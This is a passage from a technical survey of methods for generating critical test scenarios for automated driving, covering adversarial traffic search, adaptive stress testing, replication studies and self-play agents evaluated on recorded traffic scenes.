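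One of the test scenes was a street in Munich with a parked car blocking the lane. The method raised the speed of the car under test from 14 to 17.9 m/s and pushed the cars in the next lane closer together, leaving only one narrow gap to merge into. On a rural road, it placed an oncoming truck inside a construction zone that had room for only one vehicle. The car under test had to brake hard, let the truck out and get through before another car arrived. The calculations for the two scenes took 6 and 35 seconds, respectively.

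The method can choose starts that are hardly realistic. In the simplest scene, which contained only a static obstacle, it could change only the car's own speed, and it raised that from 20 to 44.8 m/s (161 km/h). The car could still have avoided a collision from that start.

*Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Klischat and Althoff, 2019) extended the method to intersections. It replaced the proportional approximation with evolutionary search and varied the other cars' acceleration as well as the initial configuration. A scene with three other cars had nine parameters and took 22 minutes. A highway scene with 13 cars had 39 parameters and took over three hours. *Scenario Factory*, by Klischat, Liu and colleagues, later generated critical scenes on OpenStreetMap road networks from around the world.

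None of these searches runs the agent under test. Klischat and Althoff consider this an advantage because the same scenes can be used to compare many agents. They also argue that a crash is a poor sign of difficulty, since it may have been easy to avoid, and a good driver may get through a very dangerous scene unharmed. The disadvantage is that these searches provide no information about where a particular agent is weak.

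Also, even if a safe path existed, a driver might not have been able to find it. Klischat and Althoff calculate the drivable area from the other cars' complete future paths, which no driver knows, and they look only three seconds ahead.

In one of Klischat and Althoff's scenes, a car comes from the left and ignores the right of way of the car under test, which has to make an emergency stop or swerve. They count this as a useful test because an agent should protect its passengers even when someone else would be to blame. A tester who cares only about the agent's own faults might exclude such a crash.

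### The crashes that Dynasto counts

Humeniuk and colleagues classify a crash by whether the adversary vehicle left the agent enough room. Let *F* be the speed of the following car, *L* the speed of the leading car and *b* the rate at which both can brake. The safe distance is then

*d* = (*F*² − *L*²)/(2*b*) + *F*τ + *m*,

where τ is the follower's reaction time and *m* is a fixed margin. The first term is the extra distance the faster car needs to stop, and the second is the distance it covers before it starts to brake. With the values given earlier (*b* = 5 m/s², τ = 0.2 s and *m* = 5 m), a follower at 25 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s needs

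(625 − 400)/10 + 25 × 0.2 + 5 = 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 m.

A crash is invalid if the adversary vehicle did any of the following beforehand:

1. It moved into the agent's lane, ahead of the agent, at less than the safe distance.
2. It braked ahead of the agent in the same lane at less than the safe distance.
3. It accelerated while behind the agent in the same lane.

A separate formula sets a safe sideways distance, and a crash is always invalid if the adversary turned into the agent while alongside it. All other crashes between the two vehicles are valid. A program applies these rules to the recording of each crash, and Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated it on 50 scenes they had labelled by hand.

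The manoeuvres come from ISO 34502, an international standard for testing the safety of automated driving. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) explain in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* how the standard derives 24 highway scenarios. The standard combines three types of road (the main carriageway, a merge zone and an exit zone) with two behaviours of the car under test (keeping its lane or changing it) and four behaviours of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating or decelerating). The aim is to list systematically the dangerous situations that developers can reasonably foresee, and in which an automated car should avoid a collision if it can.

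Three of the 24 scenarios involve a third vehicle. Dynasto covers four of the other 21, all on the main carriageway and begun by the adversary. The list of manoeuvres comes from the standard, and the distance formula from older work on collision avoidance.

### Step 1: training the adversary vehicle

The tests take place on a two-lane highway in HighwayEnv, with one agent and one adversary. Humeniuk and colleagues took the two agents from *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, by Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella. Both agents learned by reinforcement, with rewards for driving fast, avoiding collisions and staying in the right lane. Each trained for 8,000 steps, one with a single rule-based car and the other with four defensive ones.

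At each step the adversary can change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It learns with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each action so the adversary can pick the best one. At the start of every training run, both cars travel at 25 m/s and the adversary is 32 to 80 m ahead. This gap is well above the safe distance, which is only 10 m when the cars travel at equal speeds.

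The adversary earns a small reward whenever it is within the safe distance, and the reward grows as the gap closes, reaching 0.5 points per step at half the safe distance. A valid crash adds 30 points. An invalid crash subtracts 0.2 points for each metre the gap was short of the required distance when the unsafe manoeuvre began, so an adversary that brakes 22.5 m ahead of the agent when the formula requires 32.5 m loses 2 points.

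These rewards partly conflict. The step-by-step reward draws the adversary close to the agent, but braking or cutting in at that distance makes any resulting crash invalid. The large bonus is needed to make a valid crash worth more than staying close. An adversary that stayed at half the safe distance for all 40 steps would collect 20 points without crashing, while a single valid crash earns at least 30.

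For each valid failure, Dynasto saves the initial configuration and the adversary's action at every step.

### Step 2: replaying the recordings from new starts

A genetic algorithm then searches over 11 numbers. Ten give the position, lane, target lane, heading and speed of each vehicle, and the eleventh selects one of the saved recordings. Speeds range from 20 to 29 m/s, and headings stay within 4.6° of straight ahead. For each candidate, the adversary repeats the recorded actions from its new starting point while the agent responds as usual. Dynasto applies the three rules again to any crash and uses the total reward from Step 1 as the fitness score.

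Suppose that in one recording the adversary brakes 40 m ahead of the agent, with both cars at 25 m/s. The rules require a gap of only 10 m, so a crash would be valid. If a new start leads to the same manoeuvre with the agent at 29 m/s and the adversary at 20 m/s, a crash is more likely, but the rules require 55 m, so it would be invalid. The algorithm therefore has to find starts that make the scene harder for the agent but still leave it the required gap.

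Replaying avoids training a new adversary for every start, but the replayed adversary no longer reacts to the agent. If the agent changes lane earlier than it did in the recording, the adversary may brake in a lane the agent has already left. Step 2 can therefore find new starts for manoeuvres the adversary has already learned, but it can't adapt those manoeuvres to what the agent does.

### How many valid failures it found

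Each method in the comparison had 4,000 evaluations. Dynasto used 3,000 to train the adversary and 1,000 to search over starts, which is about ten generations of 100. Humeniuk and colleagues repeated every experiment at least ten times and removed near-duplicate failures before counting the rest.

Dynasto found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the same kind of adversary without the search over initial configurations. The adversary without the search found more than a genetic algorithm that planned a fixed sequence of actions in advance. An adversary rewarded for every crash, valid or not, found the fewest, because its reward did not favor valid crashes, which are harder to cause.

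The gain suggests that Step 2, the last 1,000 evaluations, found new failures at a higher rate than Step 1. Dynasto found roughly 200 distinct failures per agent, so the adversary alone must have found about 120. It presumably had found no more than that after the 3,000 evaluations of Step 1, which leaves about 80 for Step 2. That is one new failure in every 13 evaluations, compared with at most one in 25 during Step 1.

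Some of the improvement comes from trying a wider range of starts. Humeniuk and colleagues also ran a version of Dynasto that chose its starts at random. On the second agent, the genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than random starts and, in this comparison, 78% more than the adversary alone. Random starts therefore found about 36% more failures than the adversary alone, nearly half of the total gain, but the 36% difference was not statistically significant. On the first agent, the genetic algorithm also clearly beat random starts.

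Humeniuk and colleagues also tried running the two steps together, training the adversary while a genetic algorithm changed the starts. Dynasto, which runs the steps in sequence, found 11% more failures than this combined method on the first agent and about 78% more on the second. The combined method sometimes did better in individual runs, but its results were less stable, perhaps because the adversary had to learn while its starting conditions kept changing.

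### From 200 failures to 12 failure modes

Two failures count as distinct if the cars' relative positions and speeds differ enough over the last eight steps before the crash. A new start easily changes these numbers, which means many failures counted as distinct may have the same cause. Humeniuk and colleagues therefore grouped the failures by what happened in them.

They turned each failure into a sequence of codes, one for each step. The code 6 means that the adversary cut in ahead of the agent, 7 means that it slowed down in the agent's lane, 0 means that nothing notable happened and 999 marks the collision. For example, the sequence

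0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999

describes an adversary that cuts in, waits and then slows down until the agent hits it. The distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If the cut-in happens one step later and everything after it is delayed too, the distance is 1. Each failure is then linked to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for smaller distances, and an algorithm called Leiden divides the network into tightly linked groups.

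This reduced the roughly 200 failures per agent to about 12 failure modes. In one, the adversary slows down ahead of the agent in the same lane, and the agent fails to brake and runs into it. In another, the adversary changes lane and the agent copies the manoeuvre too closely, hitting the adversary from the side. Doreste and colleagues had seen a similar crash, in which both cars changed lane at the same moment. The second agent also had a failure mode of its own, in which it moved to avoid the adversary, then changed lane while the adversary was still beside it.

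Dynasto found about 50% more failure modes than the adversary alone. The genetic algorithm found about 10% more than random starts, but the difference was not statistically significant. As with MDPFuzz in CARLA, a guided search may find clearly more failures but few or no additional failure modes.

The grouping is easier to interpret than clusters of raw positions, but it has weaknesses. A crash just after the adversary cuts in and a crash just after the agent cuts in are only one substitution apart, the same distance as two crashes that are identical except for one uneventful step. A change in who made the dangerous move therefore counts no more than a slight delay. Leiden also assigns every failure to a group, so a unique failure can be grouped with its nearest neighbours and overlooked. Humeniuk and colleagues chose the settings that best reproduced seven groups in about 100 hand-labelled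 scenes, and other settings could give more or fewer than 12 modes.

### How much the rules depend on assumptions

Reimann and colleagues use a different safe distance to identify danger in recorded traffic. They assume the follower takes 0.6 s to react and may still be accelerating during that time. It then brakes at 6 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². They chose the follower's braking rate to match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. The table compares the resulting distances with those from Dynasto's formula for a one-second reaction time.

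| Speeds of follower and leader | Dynasto | Dynasto's formula with 1 s | Reimann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 m/s | 10 m | 30 m | 42 m |
| 25 and 20 m/s | 32.5 m | 52.5 m | 56 m |
| 29 and 20 m/s | 55 m | 78 m | 79 m |

If an adversary at 20 m/s brakes 40 m ahead of an agent at 25 m/s and the agent hits it, the crash is valid under Dynasto's rules but would be invalid with either of the other safe distances. For a given set of crashes, a longer safe distance can only lower the number of valid failures. Dynasto's totals therefore depend on its reaction time of 0.2 s, which is short even for some automated drivers. For example, the agents used by Doreste and colleagues made only one decision per second.

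This is less serious in HighwayEnv than it looks. Doreste and colleagues also limited the cars' normal speeds to between 20 and 30 m/s, so the adversary could slow down but not stop. If Dynasto used the same settings, an agent at 25 m/s would get 5 m closer to a car at 20 m/s during a one-second delay and another 2.5 m closer while braking to the same speed. Even with a car's length added, the agent would need less than half of the required 32.5 m. Most crashes of this kind were probably avoidable, which agrees with what Humeniuk and colleagues found when they inspected examples by hand. On a real road, the leading car can stop, and an agent with the same delay would need the full 52.5 m.

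Rerunning the crashes with a better driver, as Nishiyama and colleagues did, would check the labels directly. Humeniuk and colleagues did not do this, so their labels are based only on the rules and the inspection.

The rules also classify a crash as valid unless they detect one of the listed manoeuvres, so the agent gets the blame for any danger the list omits. For example, no rule checks the starting distance between the vehicles. If Step 2 put a slow adversary just ahead of a fast agent and the recording began with a few uneventful steps, the agent could crash before it could react, and no rule would apply.

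It is unclear whether Step 2 can produce such a start. The published range for the adversary's starting position has a minimum of 395 m and a maximum of 364 m, which must be a misprint. If the minimum is really 295 m, as in Step 1, the range overlaps with the agent's, which ends at 304 m. Reimann and colleagues had a similar problem with recordings that began in a dangerous situation, and solved it by requiring a short safe period at the start. The same requirement would solve the problem in Dynasto.

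The third rule may wrongly invalidate other crashes because it has no distance limit and applies to the whole rollout. If the adversary speeds up far behind the agent, overtakes it and drives on normally, a later crash is invalid even if the agent caused it by changing lanes carelessly.

Close cut-ins, which Dynasto excludes, also happen often on real roads. Reimann and colleagues searched drone recordings of German highways and found 99,656 pairs of vehicles that at some point came closer than the study's safe distance. That distance is longer than Dynasto's, so not all of these pairs would break Dynasto's rules. Even so, an agent will meet drivers who leave too little room, and it should avoid a crash with them whenever it can. A developer could keep the invalid failures in a separate list and rerun them to see which were avoidable.

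### Weak agents and empty roads

The agents under test trained for only 8,000 steps, so they were probably easy to defeat. If a step is a single decision and the agents made one per second, that is a little over two hours of driving. However, Humeniuk and colleagues also use "steps" for whole test runs, so the agents may have trained for much longer.

Doreste and colleagues found clearer evidence of weakness. Their agent almost never crashed behind the kind of rule-based car it had trained with, but it crashed in 39% of episodes behind a car that acted at random. Retraining against a learned adversary eliminated the crashes with that adversary. The agent had learned to slow down to 20 m/s, the adversary's minimum speed, so the adversary could no longer make the agent run into it. The earlier crashes were therefore avoidable, but only by a strategy that would not work on a road where the car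 ahead can stop.

The 60% to 70% gain may not carry over to a better agent, because step 2 replays recordings of valid failures and the adversary might find only a handful of them in 3,000 evaluations.

Another limit is that Dynasto uses only two vehicles. A single adversary can't reproduce one of the ISO 34502 scenarios, in which the car ahead of the agent changes lane and reveals a much slower car. The agent also nearly always has an empty space to escape into, because there is only one other car on two lanes. In dense traffic, such as Klischat and Althoff's scene with 13 other cars, an adversary could keep its distance and the agent might still have nowhere to go. A rule that checks only the adversary's distance would then count an unavoidable crash as the agent's fault.

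## Searching the traffic's behaviour after the start

Dynasto varies both the start and the adversary vehicle's manoeuvres, so its results don't fully separate their effects. Other experiments keep the initial configuration fixed, or nearly fixed, and change only what happens afterwards.

A search over starts alone can miss crashes that also depend on what other traffic does afterwards. Suppose the agent with the half-second delay from the braking example follows another car at a distance of 10 m, with both travelling at 25 m/s. If the car ahead always holds its speed, a tester could try every gap without finding a failure. If that car brakes to a standstill at 5 m/s², the agent travels 12.5 m before it starts to brake at the same rate, so it crashes. With a gap of 20 m, it would have stopped in time.

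### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way a run from a given start can fail. The search method chooses a disturbance at every time step, which is something the simulator would normally draw at random, such as a pedestrian's change of pace or an error in a sensor reading. Because the search method sets everything that would otherwise be random, the same start and disturbances always produce the same run.

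The method comes from work on aircraft collision avoidance. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. One of their search methods learned by reinforcement, with this reward:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car hits the pedestrian | 0 |
| The run ends without a crash | −10,000 − 1,000 × distance between car and pedestrian |
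| Any other step | −log(1 + *M*) |

*M*, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how unusual a disturbance is. If the disturbance's components are independent, *M* is the square root of the sum of their squares, with each measured in standard deviations from its mean. If a pedestrian accelerates two standard deviations more than average while a sensor is off by one standard deviation, *M* is √5, or about 2.2, and the penalty is 1.2 points. The large penalty makes any crash score better than no crash, and the small penalties favour crashes that result from more ordinary disturbances.

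This reward only approximates likelihood. Under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume, the negative log-probability of a disturbance grows with *M*²/2. The reward subtracts 6.9 points in total for ten steps with *M* = 1 but only 2.4 for a single step with *M* = 10, so it favours one large disturbance over ten small ones. Under the assumed distribution, the large disturbance is e⁴⁵ times less likely than the ten small ones together.

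The car under test followed written rules and reacted only to pedestrians already on the road. When the pedestrian began 2 m from the centre of the car's lane, the search had to turn them towards the car to cause a crash, and the best run scored −62. From 4 m away, the car hit a pedestrian who did little more than walk straight on, and the score was −1.7. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the first crash and the car for the second, because it ignored the pedestrian until they stepped off the kerb. Testing only the 2 m start would have found a crash but missed this fault in the car.

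This method often finds crashes like the one from 2 m. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that it tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. They found a wider range of failures after adding knowledge about driving to the reward.

Running a separate search from every start soon becomes impractical. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) described the start of the pedestrian scene with five numbers: the pedestrian's two coordinates and walking speed, and the car's position and speed. Testing two values of each number gives 32 starts, and testing three gives 243. Instead of searching from each start separately, they trained one neural network that takes the start as an input and chooses disturbances for any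 start in the range.

To test it, they divided the range into 32 cells. When they sampled starts within each cell, the network caused a crash in all 32. When they started only from the centres, it caused a crash from 25, while networks trained separately for each centre did so from 30. But its crashes needed less unusual disturbances than theirs, and the likeliest crash it found did not start at a centre, so a search from the centres alone would have missed it. The network also found crashes elsewhere in the seven cells where it failed from the centre, so one crash in a cell is little evidence about the rest of that cell.

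### Steering eight cars around a learned agent

Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a deep Q-network agent that drives on a three-lane highway in HighwayEnv. They put 40 vehicles on the road and let the search control the eight nearest to the agent. Each of the eight had the same five actions as Dynasto's adversary, which makes 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations at every step. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and mostly explores the promising branches.

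The usual reward requires a probability for each combination, and no good model of those probabilities existed. Du and Driggs-Campbell therefore based the reward on danger instead of likelihood. People labelled states from simulated runs as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict the labels. When the network was uncertain, the reward relied more on a simple measure based on the gap to the car ahead.

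They also tried using the agent's own estimates to define danger, calling a state critical if the agent rated its best action much higher than its average action. This definition picks out some safe states and misses some dangerous ones. An agent with cars on both sides and a comfortable gap ahead has only one good action, so the state counts as critical although it is safe. Just before an unavoidable crash, all actions are equally bad, so the state doesn't count as critical.

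Du and Driggs-Campbell compared the rewards by measuring what share of time steps in the runs that ended in failure were unsafe under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for safe driving. Adding guidance from the human labels to the gap measure raised the median share from 21% to 32% in one of two starts. The agent's own estimates raised the share only slightly.

The human labels therefore led the search to failures with more dangerous driving in them, which gives an engineer more mistakes to study in each run. The search didn't necessarily find more failures or more kinds of failure, and without a likelihood term a tester can't tell whether real drivers would ever behave like the eight cars. The unsafe shares clustered around several values from one start but around just one value from the other, which suggests that the two starts led to different mixes of failures.

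### A learned traffic controller against random actions

Du and Driggs-Campbell compared different rewards but did not include random actions as a baseline, and a fair random baseline can overturn a result. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) could not confirm the advantage of a learned traffic controller called MORLOT. Similarly, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* found no reliable benefit from MDPFuzz's density measure.

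Haq, Shin and Briand presented MORLOT in 2023. It controls a pedestrian, the car in front and the weather while TransFuser, a learned agent, drives along a fixed route in CARLA. The aim is to make TransFuser break six requirements: staying in its lane, avoiding the car in front, avoiding the pedestrian, avoiding fixed objects, finishing the route and obeying traffic lights. When nothing disturbed it, TransFuser met all six on all three test routes.

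The original study reported that MORLOT beat random actions. Giamattei and colleagues found that, by default, the published code detected collisions differently for the two methods. It used the simulator's collision sensors for MORLOT, but for random actions it used only the distance between the objects' centres, which can stay above zero when their edges touch. The table shows average violations per four-hour run, over 20 runs.

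| Method | Straight road | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random actions, distances only | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |
| Random actions, with sensors | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |

MORLOT's advantage disappeared once both methods used the sensors. Part of the reason is that MORLOT stores what it learns in a table with one row per state, and treats two states as unrelated if any of 19 measurements differs even slightly. It rarely reached the same state twice, so it had little chance to learn.

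The reward also directed MORLOT to the wrong target. For most requirements, the reward is one divided by the distance to a violation, and MORLOT always pursues whichever requirement currently has the highest reward among those not yet violated. Signs and other fixed objects stand close to the road, so the reward for approaching them stayed high, yet TransFuser never hit one in these runs. After MORLOT had found the easy violations, it spent the rest of its time trying to cause a collision with a fixed object.

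Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a deep Q-network and gave it a single goal, a collision with the car in front. On the straight road and the right turn, it caused about twice as many collisions as random actions, but on the left turn it caused fewer. The network received a small reward at every step for keeping the two cars close and a million points for a crash. On the left turn, it learned to steer the car in front back towards TransFuser, which kept them close but seldom led to a crash. With random actions, the steering commands largely cancelled out, so the car in front drove straight on, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and stopped with its tail in TransFuser's lane, where TransFuser ran into it.

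They repeated the comparison for lane keeping and for pedestrians, which makes nine comparisons across the three routes. The deep Q-network did significantly better than random actions in two, significantly worse in three, and about the same in four.

One alternative is to reward the estimated probability of a collision, which accounts for speeds as well as distances. DeepCollision, a related tool, already does this. No one has replicated DeepCollision itself, and doing so would be difficult because its simulator, LGSVL, has not been maintained since 2022 and the simulator's cloud servers have shut down.

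### A commercial truck planner

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner from a commercial autonomous truck. The planner selects a path using a hierarchy of rules, then refines it with quadratic programming, a standard optimisation method, so it isn't a learned agent. The study therefore provides evidence about the search methods, but little about the weaknesses of learned driving.

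In the main scene, a car cuts in ahead of the truck. The search adds errors to the position at which the truck perceives the nearest vehicle, but doesn't alter the traffic itself. Along the road, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance, so 2 m for a car 50 m away.

Warner and colleagues compared random errors with adaptive stress testing and with *diffusion-based failure sampling*. The diffusion method runs a batch of error sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model to produce similar ones, and repeats.

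| Method | Training runs | Evaluation runs | Crashes in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | none | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | about 284 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 9 |

By the 3/*n* rule, the random result implies a crash rate below about 0.15%. In the same kind of test, a car that followed the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40% of runs, so the truck's planner was much harder to make crash than the cars in earlier studies.

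Each guided method used 1,000 training runs before its 300 evaluation runs. Before that, Warner and colleagues had tried 15 settings of adaptive stress testing for 300 runs each, another 4,500 in all. Random testing therefore used fewer runs overall, but the diffusion method still found crashes at a much higher rate than random testing did.

Adaptive stress testing caused 284 crashes, but they all followed a similar pattern. The diffusion method caused only nine, but an engineer might learn more from them because they were more varied and required errors that were much more probable.

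Warner and colleagues divided those nine by how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid the collision. They called four unavoidable because the required deceleration exceeded 7 m/s², the truck's maximum. They judged the other five to be the planner's fault.

The division is rough. The required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so the truck might have avoided some of the four collisions by braking slightly earlier. In the other five, the brakes were strong enough, but the planner had false positions, and a planner can't brake for a car that it perceives in another lane. Unlike Dynasto's rules for valid failures, this criterion depends only on what was physically possible.

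### Compressing the disturbances

Each crash comes with a long list of position errors, two for every time step. To find out what the lists had in common, Warner and colleagues applied *principal component analysis* to 300 crashes from adaptive stress testing. This technique finds a small set of patterns that can be added together in different amounts to approximate every list. They sorted the patterns into three groups and converted each group back into a single sequence of errors.

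Replaying these sequences caused crashes in every scene tested, including cut-ins that differed from the original. The sequences left out much of the detail, since the first three patterns accounted for only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road. The crashes seem to depend on a consistent bias in the errors. Warner and colleagues report that a cut-in crash required errors that shifted the car's perceived position to the left, and such a shift can have the same effect when the car cuts in slightly earlier or later.

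A separate test used the trained search itself, which can adjust its errors as the scene develops. The truck crashed in all 100 runs when the cut-in distance was 5 m longer and in all 100 when it was 5 m shorter.

The error model in the 2,000 safe random runs appears to draw each step's error independently, which makes a steady bias to one side almost impossible. A badly calibrated sensor could produce such a bias. The runs therefore support the planner's safety only under the assumed errors, and a tester who expected persistent errors would need a different error model.

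### Reusing an adversary from other starts

A fixed sequence of errors could transfer between cut-ins because it applies to the perceived car wherever that car is. A fixed sequence of manoeuvres, such as one of Dynasto's recordings, is less likely to transfer because it can't adapt to what the agent does. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) instead train an adversary that reacts to what it observes, and study when it will still succeed from a new start.

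They first used a game in which a pursuer chases an evader around a grid. A pursuer trained on a 4-by-4 grid succeeded from 163 of the 240 possible starts, or 68%, compared with about 10% for pursuers with random policies. Without retraining, it succeeded from only 9% of starts on a 10-by-10 grid, still far more than the random pursuer's 0.3%.

Qin and colleagues also prove a condition under which a failure carries over. Let τ be the margin by which the adversary makes the car under test break its safety rule, *T* the number of steps and γ the discount factor. The adversary receives its reward only at the end, so if its training is perfect, the value of the start is γᵀτ. From another start whose value differs by at most δ, the margin is at least

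τ − δ/γᵀ.

With γ = 0.99, *T* = 100, τ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the margin is at least 0.73, and the adversary succeeds again. In the grid game, 97% to 100% of starts with values close to that of a known failure also led to failure.

This result is weaker than it may appear, because the value of a start already reflects how badly the car under test will do from it. The theorem doesn't establish that two starts a metre apart have similar values. Training is also imperfect. If the learned values can be wrong by up to α, the guaranteed margin drops by a further 2α/γᵀ. In a run of 500 steps, an error of 0.01 lowers the margin by about 3, which is enough to eliminate the guarantee.

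Qin and colleagues tested hand-written controllers in CARLA, including a cruise control that follows an adversary vehicle. One crash began with both cars at 12 m/s and 15 m apart, and the adversary also caused crashes from similar starts with longer and shorter gaps. But other failures did not recur from similar starts, which Qin and colleagues attribute to incomplete training.

Reuse matters because finding failures from a single kind of start with a learned adversary can take a lot of computation. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, trained an adversary vehicle to make the rule-based cars behind it crash while staying safe itself. They compared it with cross-entropy search, which samples settings for a predefined manoeuvre, keeps the most successful ones and samples again near those.

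| Crashes per 1,000 simulations | Single lane | Several lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy search | 528 | 118 |
| Learned adversary | 104 | 155 |

The learned adversary found more crashes than cross-entropy search only on roads with several lanes, where it had room to steer. Each of its simulations there took 7.2 seconds, compared with 2.2 for cross-entropy search, so in equal simulation time cross-entropy search would have found about two and a half times as many crashes as the learned adversary. A learned adversary could make up for the extra time if testers could use it from many new starts without retraining, but Chang and colleagues report no test of that.

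### Start, disturbance or both

A particular start is enough to cause some failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes cases in which an autopilot failed from a given position and speed wherever the tester placed the other vehicles. Most of these failures occurred during lane changes, where three of the eight autopilots, including TransFuser, did not move at all, but some failures led to accidents. The case of the pedestrian who starts 4 m from the lane's centre is nearly as simple, because the pedestrian only had to walk normally for the failure to occur. A search over initial configurations can find such failures without controlling the traffic.

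The truck's crashes depended mainly on the disturbance. Random errors caused no crashes in the original scene, but a consistent bias caused them there and in similar scenes. A tester who used ordinary sensor errors and varied only the cut-in distance would probably have missed these crashes. The published transfer tests cover only cut-ins, so it is unclear whether the same bias would be dangerous in other traffic.

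The crash behind a braking car and the crash with the pedestrian who starts 2 m away both depend on the initial configuration and on the traffic's later behaviour. TransFuser's collisions seem to as well. It completed all three routes safely when undisturbed, and the same random actions caused about eleven collisions with the car in front on the left turn but fewer than one on the right turn.

TransFuser's underlying fault, however, is simpler than the events that exposed it. On every route, TransFuser failed to avoid a car that had stopped partly in its lane. Once the search over behaviour had revealed this fault, a tester could place a stationary car there from the beginning and vary the car's position and angle, and TransFuser's speed. This search over starts would take much less compute and could show how far the fault extends.

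## Self-play agents tested from recorded traffic scenes

Since 2025, several groups have trained driving agents by *self-play*, in which a single policy drives every vehicle in the scene. They usually test these agents from recorded traffic scenes and don't search for hard initial configurations.

### One policy in every car

In self-play, all vehicles share the same network weights, but each observes the scene from its own position and chooses its own actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the shared weights using the experience of all the vehicles. At first they crash constantly. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around each car, because the same policy drives every vehicle.

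Self-play needs huge amounts of simulated driving, so most self-play simulators leave out camera images and give the policy a list of nearby vehicles and road segments. GPUDrive and PufferDrive, two such simulators, can take their initial configurations from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of nine-second traffic recordings. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes the usual way to convert a recording. Each road user starts at its first recorded position with its last valid recorded position as its goal, and the policy decides how to drive between them.

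Starting from a recorded scene puts the simulated cars where real cars were, and a human driver reached each goal in the time allowed. A goal may still be unreachable in a given rollout, because the other cars no longer follow their recorded paths and may block the way.

### The GPUDrive study

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on 10,000 recorded scenes and tested it on 10,000 others. Training took a day on one graphics card. The policy was a small network with about 50,000 weights, whose only input was the current state of the scene within 50 m. It earned 1 point for getting within 2 m of its goal and lost 0.75 points for a collision or for leaving the road. The scenes had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

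In the unseen scenes, an average of 0.44% of vehicles collided and 0.31% left the road. The rates in the training scenes were almost the same, so the policy had not simply memorised those scenes. But the rates depend on which vehicles count and how the average treats them:

| Scenes | Vehicles counted | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | all, averaged by scene | 99.81% | 0.44% | 0.31% |
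| Training | all, averaged by scene | 99.84% | 0.38% | 0.26% |
| Training | all, pooled | 99.72% | 0.26% | 0.35% |
| Training | only those that must drive more than 2 m | 99.40% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Many recorded vehicles start next to their goals and only have to stay put. Leaving them out more than doubles the off-road rate. Averaging by scene also gives more weight to vehicles in scenes with fewer vehicles. If one of two cars leaves the road in one scene and none of 20 does in another, the average by scene is 25%, but the rate across all 22 cars is 4.5%.

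At least one vehicle failed in 896 of the 10,000 unseen scenes, or about 9% (the same paper elsewhere gives 862). This is the most relevant figure for a tester who treats the whole scene as one initial configuration. It is ten times the share of vehicles that failed, because most of these scenes had only one failure among many vehicles.

Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that their agents crash about once every 30 minutes. For human drivers in San Francisco, they cite one crash per 24,800 km, which is hundreds of hours of city driving.

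The worst 0.5% of scenes for each type of failure showed different patterns for leaving the road and for collisions. Vehicles tended to leave the road where the layout was unusual or tight, such as in roundabouts, parking lots and narrow lane entries, and large vehicles had the most trouble. Collisions were common at intersections, on fast highways and in crowds, where one driver has to let another go first. Roundabouts accounted for 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates. Some vehicles with distant goals crashed while trying to squeeze past others before the nine seconds ran out, so the time limit probably contributed.

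### Starts that nobody recorded

A sample of 10,000 scenes is large enough to measure the 9% rate to within about 0.6 percentage points if future scenes resemble those in the dataset. It provides very little information about other initial configurations.

Cornelisse and colleagues took 13 of the test scenes and moved the goals of the 27 vehicles in them to positions behind the vehicles, leaving everything else unchanged. Fewer than 2% of the vehicles in the training data have to reverse or make a U-turn, and most of those are pulling out of a parking space. The share of vehicles that reached their goals dropped from 100% to 53.5%, and 10% collided.

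Within 15 minutes of further training the policy on the 13 altered scenes, every vehicle reached its goal. But the test used the same 13 scenes, so the policy may not have learned to turn around in other scenes.

Recordings also contain few starts from which a driver has to recover from a mistake. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a planner that start near the edge of the road. The version trained through self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the one trained by behaviour cloning drifts off the road. Self-play often produces such states during training, so its agents may handle them well, but tests that use only recorded starts will rarely measure this.

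Testers can at least pick out the harder recordings. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, ranked recorded scenes with a formula based on:

- how many other vehicles' recorded paths crossed the test car's path
- how often the recorded driver changed acceleration or steering
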